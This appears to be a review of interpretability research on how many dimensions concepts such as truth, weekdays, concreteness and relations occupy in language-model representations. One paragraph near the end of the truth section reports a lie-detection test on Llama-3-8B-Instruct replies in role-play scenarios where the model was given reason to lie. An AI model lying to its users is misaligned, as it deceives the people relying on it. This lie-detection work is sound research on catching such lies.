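Some very different tasks shared a direction. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and combined statements about cities. But a probe trained on counting with two cities scored only 0.57 on counting with five, while a probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82. Performance already dropped with three cities, perhaps because the model can check both cities when there are only two.

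These failures are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not measure how well the models could answer the questions. A model that cannot count the cities has no correct answer to represent. The harder statements were also longer, so length could explain part of the difference.

### Counting the dimensions needed to classify

Cho and colleagues measured the dimension of the TruthfulQA representations in three ways. The intrinsic dimension of the full set, estimated with MLE, was 20 to 55 in early layers and 8 to 12 at the layer where probes worked best. This estimate also reflects variation in topic and wording unrelated to correctness.

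The discriminative dimension is the number of directions that help a classifier. One study estimated it with partial least squares, which picks directions one at a time for their covariance with the labels, and trained a probe on the first k directions. Across 11 models, the probe's score peaked at 2 to 8 directions and then fell. For GPT-2, the score was 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 with a second direction.

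The peak at two to eight components mainly reflects how many it takes to estimate one good direction from this dataset, so it does not mean that correctness occupies two to eight dimensions. A linear probe uses a single direction however many inputs it has. The first partial least squares direction is the difference between the two class averages, and later ones can help the probe cancel correlated noise. Past the peak, the probe has too many weights for the available labels and fits noise.

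Another result from the same study supports this view. Inside the chosen subspace, a rule that assigned each answer to the nearer class average scored within 0.02 of the trained probe. The boundary between two averages is flat, so a single direction defines it. Using two or three averages per class made the results worse.

Cho and colleagues estimated the third measure, the causal dimension, by using distributed alignment search on five models to swap k directions between correct and incorrect answers. The best k was between 1 and 5, and they conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. But the best k is not necessarily the smallest k that works, and some of the differences in score were slight. For example, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.944 with three directions and 0.935 with 32.

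Vicidomini compared a single axis with a full linear probe on pairs of affirmative sentences that differed in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis was the leading direction of the differences within pairs. The table shows the AUROC of both methods at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
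| CounterFact, often obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The widening gap shows that the direction with the largest differences is not always the best one for telling true from false, and on the mixed set it is a poor choice. Vicidomini takes the gap as evidence that truth needs more dimensions when the model does not know the facts or when the material is mixed, but the full probe also uses only one direction.

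The evidence about knowledge is also thin. The gap is 0.011 larger on obscure facts than on familiar ones, which is half the sampling error of one AUROC with 250 pairs (about 0.022). Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact comparison in 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters and reports that, within a family, the gap shrinks as models reproduce more facts. Two families do not fit this pattern. The instruction-tuned Gemma model reproduced slightly fewer facts than its base model, but its gap was 0.007, compared with 0.098 for the base model. The larger Granite model reproduced more facts than the smaller one and had a slightly larger gap.

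The effect of mixing is larger, although the figures for familiar and mixed facts come from one small model and one author. Vicidomini also fitted separate axes for 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's citizenship or a product's manufacturer. The pattern of angles between these axes was similar across the 14 models, correlating positively in all 91 pairs. This suggests that true–false differences vary systematically with the kind of fact, consistent with the topic-specific directions that Bürger and colleagues found.

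### The effect of reading position

Ending sentences with a full stop can change how many dimensions truth appears to have. Vicidomini ended each sentence with a full stop and read the representation there, so both sentences in a pair had the same final token and any difference between their representations must have come from earlier tokens. Without the full stop, the final token is the word that differs, such as "star" or "planet", so the representation mixes information about truth with the identity of the word.

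Removing the full stop reduced the average gap between the axis and the full probe from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models, and truth then looked almost one-dimensional in all of them. Vicidomini attributes this to the words themselves, because true and false statements were already slightly distinguishable at the embedding layer, before the network has computed anything. The axes found with and without the full stop had a cosine similarity of only 0.474.

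Instructions have a related effect. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with a prompt that asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts, the two prompts gave almost perpendicular truth directions. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Without the word "Answer", the direction was close to the one for plain statements, even with the question still there. Putting an irrelevant sentence before the statement and keeping "Answer:" also moved the direction, though by less. The shift therefore seems to depend on both the request and a position where the model is about to reply.

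### Cones of truth directions

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) counts the directions that can change a model's answer, using a method adapted from work on refusal. A concept cone is a set of directions that are all supposed to control the same concept. Given perpendicular unit vectors v₁, ..., vₖ, it contains every combination λ₁v₁ + ... + λₖvₖ in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of a plane.

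Yu and colleagues asked models to judge simple statements with "Yes" or "No", and used gradient descent to find vectors that met three conditions. Adding a vector had to make the model say "Yes" to false statements, removing it had to make the model say "No" to true ones, and neither change should much affect its replies to unrelated instructions. They then tested 64 random directions from each cone spanned by these vectors and measured how often the model's correct answers became wrong.

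In Qwen2.5-7B, answers switched 100 per cent of the time for cones of every size from one to five dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, the rate was still 97 per cent with five dimensions. Rates varied more in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100 per cent with two dimensions to 27 per cent with five. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell to 45 per cent with two and rose to 65 per cent with five. Yu and colleagues conclude that a cone with at least five dimensions controls truth in the two models with consistently high rates.

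A model that uses only one direction could also pass much of this test. Suppose it outputs "Yes" when the score w·x exceeds a threshold, where w = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5. Adding a large enough vector along any of the five axes raises the score above the threshold, so all five perpendicular directions pass the addition test. The removal test is harder to pass, because if x lies along w, deleting one coordinate lowers the score by only a fifth. But if every representation has a large positive value in that coordinate, deleting it lowers all the scores by about the same amount and may change every answer to "No".

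The training conditions also do not distinguish truth from a tendency to say "Yes", because a direction that makes "Yes" more likely for any statement would meet the first condition, and removing it could meet the second. The five-dimensional cones are good evidence that many directions can change a yes–no answer, but weaker evidence that the model represents truth along five directions.

### How a truth direction could form

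Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that models learn to mark statements as true or false because false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps predict the text that follows. In a collection of news articles with factuality labels, 2.09 per cent of the events with a definite label were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected if they were independent.

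They trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example might be "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. Knowing whether the first attribute is correct helps the model predict the second. With very many possible attributes, this knowledge saves an average of

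−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

which reaches its maximum of one bit when ρ = ½.

The simplest version had one layer and produced a truth direction by comparing the expected attribute with the actual one. At the attribute token, the layer added a vector for the attribute that the subject predicts and subtracted a vector for the attribute that is present, so the two cancelled when the attributes matched. In a simplified example, a true statement might leave (1, 0, 0), where the first coordinate is the same for all statements, and a false one might leave (1, 1, −1). The team proved that no linear probe could separate true from false at this stage, because the uncancelled entries appear in different coordinates for different false statements.

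Normalisation makes the separation linear, so one direction separates true from false statements about every subject. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the first coordinate at 1 for the true statement but reduces it to 1/√3, or about 0.58, for the false one. Normalisation also makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true statement. During training, the small transformers first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

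This proves that a general truth direction can form, and Ravfogel and colleagues report related effects of false context in pretrained models. But in the toy data, "true" only means that a subject appears with its usual attribute. The data contain no negation or arithmetic, so the account explains something like g for memorised facts but does not predict the flipping direction.

### What remains in dispute

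The choice of data explains many of the conflicting results. Affirmative statements alone show one direction, adding negated statements reveals a second, and mixing topics or formats adds smaller ones. Other differences come from how the dimensions are counted. Partial least squares gives the number of components that help estimate a probe, and cone methods give the number of directions that can shift an answer, so neither count is directly comparable to the two directions of Bürger and colleagues.

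Whether models use the flipping direction is still open. Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on their two-dimensional subspace, and they list doing so as future work. Later layers might combine f with the polarity to compute whether a negated statement is true, or f might be left over from an earlier step.

It is also unclear whether one direction covers every kind of truth. Ying and colleagues (2026) propose a spectrum of directions, from general ones to ones specific to empirical, logical or fictional truth. Statements that need several steps of reasoning may lack a shared direction, or the models tested may be unable to work out whether they are true. The largest model in the studies that counted directions had 27 billion parameters.

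It is also unclear whether a model represents the truth of a statement it reads in the same way as the honesty of its own reply. Bürger and colleagues found some overlap. They trained a classifier on simple factual statements, using g and a separate direction for polarity, and tested it on replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in role-play scenarios, some of which gave the model a reason to lie. The classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary linear probe. The two had performed about equally well on new topics.

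## Which other concepts need more than one dimension?

Weekdays are a clearer case than truth, because several language models arrange them in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. Months show a similar pattern. Other concepts are harder to compare, because the published sizes of their subspaces range from one dimension to more than a thousand.

### Features that do not split into single directions

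Two directions that both vary with a concept might form one two-dimensional feature or two separate features that often occur together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell these cases apart. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature with several numbers is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates fall into two groups that meet either of two conditions.

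The first condition is that the groups are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. The second is that the feature is a mixture, meaning that a fixed share of the inputs has exactly zero in one group and so lies in a lower-dimensional space. Dog breeds are an example of a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because only one direction is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. A feature whose points are spread evenly around a circle is irreducible. However we turn the axes, fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the two are not independent. A straight line also crosses a circle at most twice, so no line contains a noticeable share of the points.

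Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores for a two-dimensional cloud of points. To compute the separability index, they rotated the cloud through 1,000 angles, estimated at each angle how many bits of information one coordinate gives about the other, and took the lowest value. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

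To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If the dictionary had only two vectors for a circle's plane, most points on the circle would need both, and the training penalises using extra vectors. The dictionary therefore tends to acquire many similar vectors around the circle, and grouping similar vectors recovers the plane.

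In GPT-2, three of 1,000 groups contained circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues first found the GPT-2 circles by eye. A ranking that combined the two scores placed days 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Combining the scores differently moved months down to 105th, so the test narrows the search but doesn't give a clear cut-off. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

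The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked a kind of intensity that changed the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone and took up three dimensions.

### Adding days and months

A prompt such as "Two days from Monday is" requires addition that wraps around after seven. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has circular representations of weekdays and months.

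Engels and colleagues then edited the representation of the starting day or month in the two larger models. They reduced it to five principal components, fitted a linear map from these to positions on a circle, and moved the representation to the position of a different day. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so that information about the original day elsewhere in the representation could not affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire representation. In layer 5 of Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

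The plane therefore holds enough information to identify the starting day, and later layers use it. The experiment did not test an edit along a single direction, so it doesn't establish that two dimensions are the minimum. It also doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues (2026) reported that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites this result as a reason to separate the shape of a representation from the computation that uses it.

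### A ring or seven spokes?

If the circle is continuous, the positions between two days should be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested another possible meaning, uncertainty between two days. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 6,720 sentences expressing five levels of preference between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They recorded the layer 28 representation at the final full stop and projected it onto the weekday plane.

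If a ring represents uncertainty, a sentence evenly split between Monday and Wednesday should lie halfway along the arc between them, where Tuesday is. If the representation is instead seven spokes running from the centre to the days, an uncertain sentence would stay on the spoke of one of its two days, but closer to the centre.

The results fit the spokes. For days two or three apart, the representations formed two clusters, one near each day's spoke, instead of filling the arc. The researchers analysed the clusters separately because their average would have fallen between the spokes, where few representations lay. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius when the sentence was certain to 0.43 when it was evenly split, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave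 the same pattern. The spokes of adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly.

This test covers only one position in the sentence, the full stop. The model can still attend to both day names from that position, so it may not have to store the full uncertainty there.

Other tests also found little evidence that points between the days on the circle represent times of day. Clock times such as 7 a.m. moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit along a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

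In ordinary web text, weekday representations seemed to fill much of the plane. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues put each day into the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven representations from each. The scatter for each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clusters. Context had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the circle.

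They also measured how strongly a tiny edit at layer 2 affected layer 28. Edits along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at the days themselves, so moving steadily around the ring changed the output in steps. Edits near the output gave smoother changes, which may explain why an earlier study found a continuous ring. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the representations a model normally uses.

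The claim that the days of the week need two dimensions still holds for linear dimension, because seven spokes pointing in different directions need a plane to contain them. Gupta and colleagues do not call the circle spurious. The averages for the seven days span six dimensions, but the calendar order is visible in two of them. The evidence counts against the further idea that the days lie on a continuous curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1.

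Thin spokes would also weaken the case for irreducibility. Under the strict definition, a feature is a mixture if a fixed share of its inputs lies on one straight line, and every spoke lies on a line. We could then describe the weekdays as seven one-dimensional features in the same plane, with only one of them active at a time. Real spokes have some width, so whether the weekdays count as a mixture depends on the mixture index, which Gupta and colleagues did not compute. Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, and wrote that a continuous circle would have a lower mixture index.

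### One direction for concreteness

A word is concrete if it refers to something people can perceive, so "window" is more concrete in "a broken window" than in "a window of opportunity". In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) looked for this difference in four language models. At each layer, they subtracted the average representation for sentences about abstract nouns from the average for sentences about concrete ones. They then combined the differences from all layers and kept the single direction that best summarised them.

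They chose a single direction in advance to test whether it was enough. On 500 pairs of sentences that used the same noun literally and figuratively, it gave an AUROC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onwards. They also compared it with a classifier trained on the full representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single direction scored 0.952 on one set of idioms and the classifier 0.985. The gap was wider on a set of metonyms, such as "the city" for the people who run it (0.857 and 0.963). This comparison shows how much the direction misses, but not how well a random direction would do.

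Using two, three or four directions lowered the AUROC in the middle and later layers, which Ghosh and Jiang take as evidence that concreteness is one-dimensional. But they averaged the scores along the directions, so any uninformative direction would lower the AUROC. Suppose the first coordinate separates two normally distributed classes by two standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging it with one equally variable coordinate of noise lowers the AUROC to 0.84, and with three to 0.76, whereas a classifier that could ignore the noise would still reach 0.92.

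The method compares two class averages, so it could find only one dimension of concreteness per layer. Any further directions describe how the difference between the averages changes from layer to layer.

### Ten dimensions across input formats

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for directions that represent a reasoning concept regardless of the format it is written in. They wrote 18 concepts, such as modular arithmetic and "if P then Q", in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In each of five models, they averaged the representations of each concept over all formats and ran PCA on the 18 averages.

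They kept ten components because their main score had nearly levelled off by then. The score measures how well distances between representations reflect which concept they express. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.265 with one component, 0.354 with five, 0.368 with ten and 0.374 with 17. It levels off without a clear cutoff, and the analysis could not go beyond 17 components, the most that 18 averages can span. A benchmark with 100 concepts might have given a larger subspace.

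The causal evidence does not show that the ten dimensions carry the reasoning, because a swap can score highly simply by having little effect. Yuan and Su swapped the ten dimensions between two formats of the same concept and found that 90 to 96 per cent of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Swapping the ten directions with the most variance preserved only 60 to 74 per cent. But swapping ten random directions preserved about 99 per cent, and making no edit would preserve 100.

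Removing the ten dimensions changed the output, though less than removing five dimensions that distinguish the formats. All five reported averages for the swaps also lie above their 95 per cent confidence intervals, which suggests a mistake or a mismatch in the analysis.

### About 70 dimensions for relations learned from a prompt

A language model can infer a relation, such as country to capital, from a few examples in its prompt. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied 34 such relations at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. They measured how the representations covaried with the target outputs and kept the fewest directions that explained 98 per cent of the squared covariance. This gave 68 to 73 directions out of 4,096.

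Tang and colleagues used stronger controls. The model's accuracy was 66.0 per cent with consistent examples and 40.0 per cent without them. Copying 73 dimensions from a run with consistent examples into a run with scrambled ones gave 60.5 per cent accuracy, recovering 78.8 per cent of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions recovered none of it. In another test, they tried to make the model follow a different relation. They succeeded 58.8 per cent of the time with the chosen subspace, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 per cent for one taken from an unrelated task.

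The number of directions stayed in a narrow range when the sample size or the number of examples in the prompt changed. The 98 per cent rule therefore gives stable results, but the model may not need all 70 or so directions. A subspace of 20 might have recovered nearly as much accuracy.

The subspace also seems to encode more than which relation is involved, because the averages for 34 relations can span at most 33 dimensions. Layer 30 is close to the output of a 32-layer model, so some of the directions may represent the answers themselves.

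### More than a thousand dimensions for objects

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the largest subspace, in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1 70B descriptions from a database of 1,854 objects and asked for the word each one described. For example, the answer to "Earth's natural satellite" is "moon". They then looked for directions along which the objects were arranged similarly in all the middle and late layers.

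Xu and colleagues chose the size of the subspace with a permutation test, which compares the agreement between layers with the agreement expected by chance. They report a size of 1,180 dimensions, out of a width of 8,192. They also tried other sizes and report that the results supported their choice.

To test whether the model uses the subspace, they edited the subspace and compared the effects with those of editing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They conclude that the subspace is central to the model's predictions. However, a random subspace with this many dimensions contains only about 14 per cent of a representation's squared length on average, so the random-subspace edits may have been smaller.

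### Why the sizes differ

| Study | What the subspace distinguishes | Selection rule | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Jiang | Concrete and abstract uses of nouns | Fixed in advance | 1 |
| Yuan and Su | 18 reasoning concepts | Score levels off | 10 |
| Tang and colleagues | 34 relations and their answers | 98% of squared covariance | 68–73 |
| Xu and colleagues | Up to 1,854 objects | More agreement than chance | 1,180 |

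The studies measured different things. Concreteness is a single contrast, while the object subspace has to separate the words of a large vocabulary. The dimension of that subspace is therefore not the dimension of any one concept in it, and "moon" might occupy a single direction.

The selection rules would give different sizes even for the same data. Suppose the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i². Keeping only the strongest direction gives a size of one, keeping enough directions to explain 85 per cent of the variance gives four, and raising that threshold to 98 per cent gives 30. Keeping every direction whose variance is above a chance level of one hundred-thousandth of the largest variance gives 316. With more data, the chance level would usually fall and the count would rise, even though the representations had not changed.

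A concept can also have more distinct directions than distinct effects on behaviour. Researchers have found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them has much the same effect.
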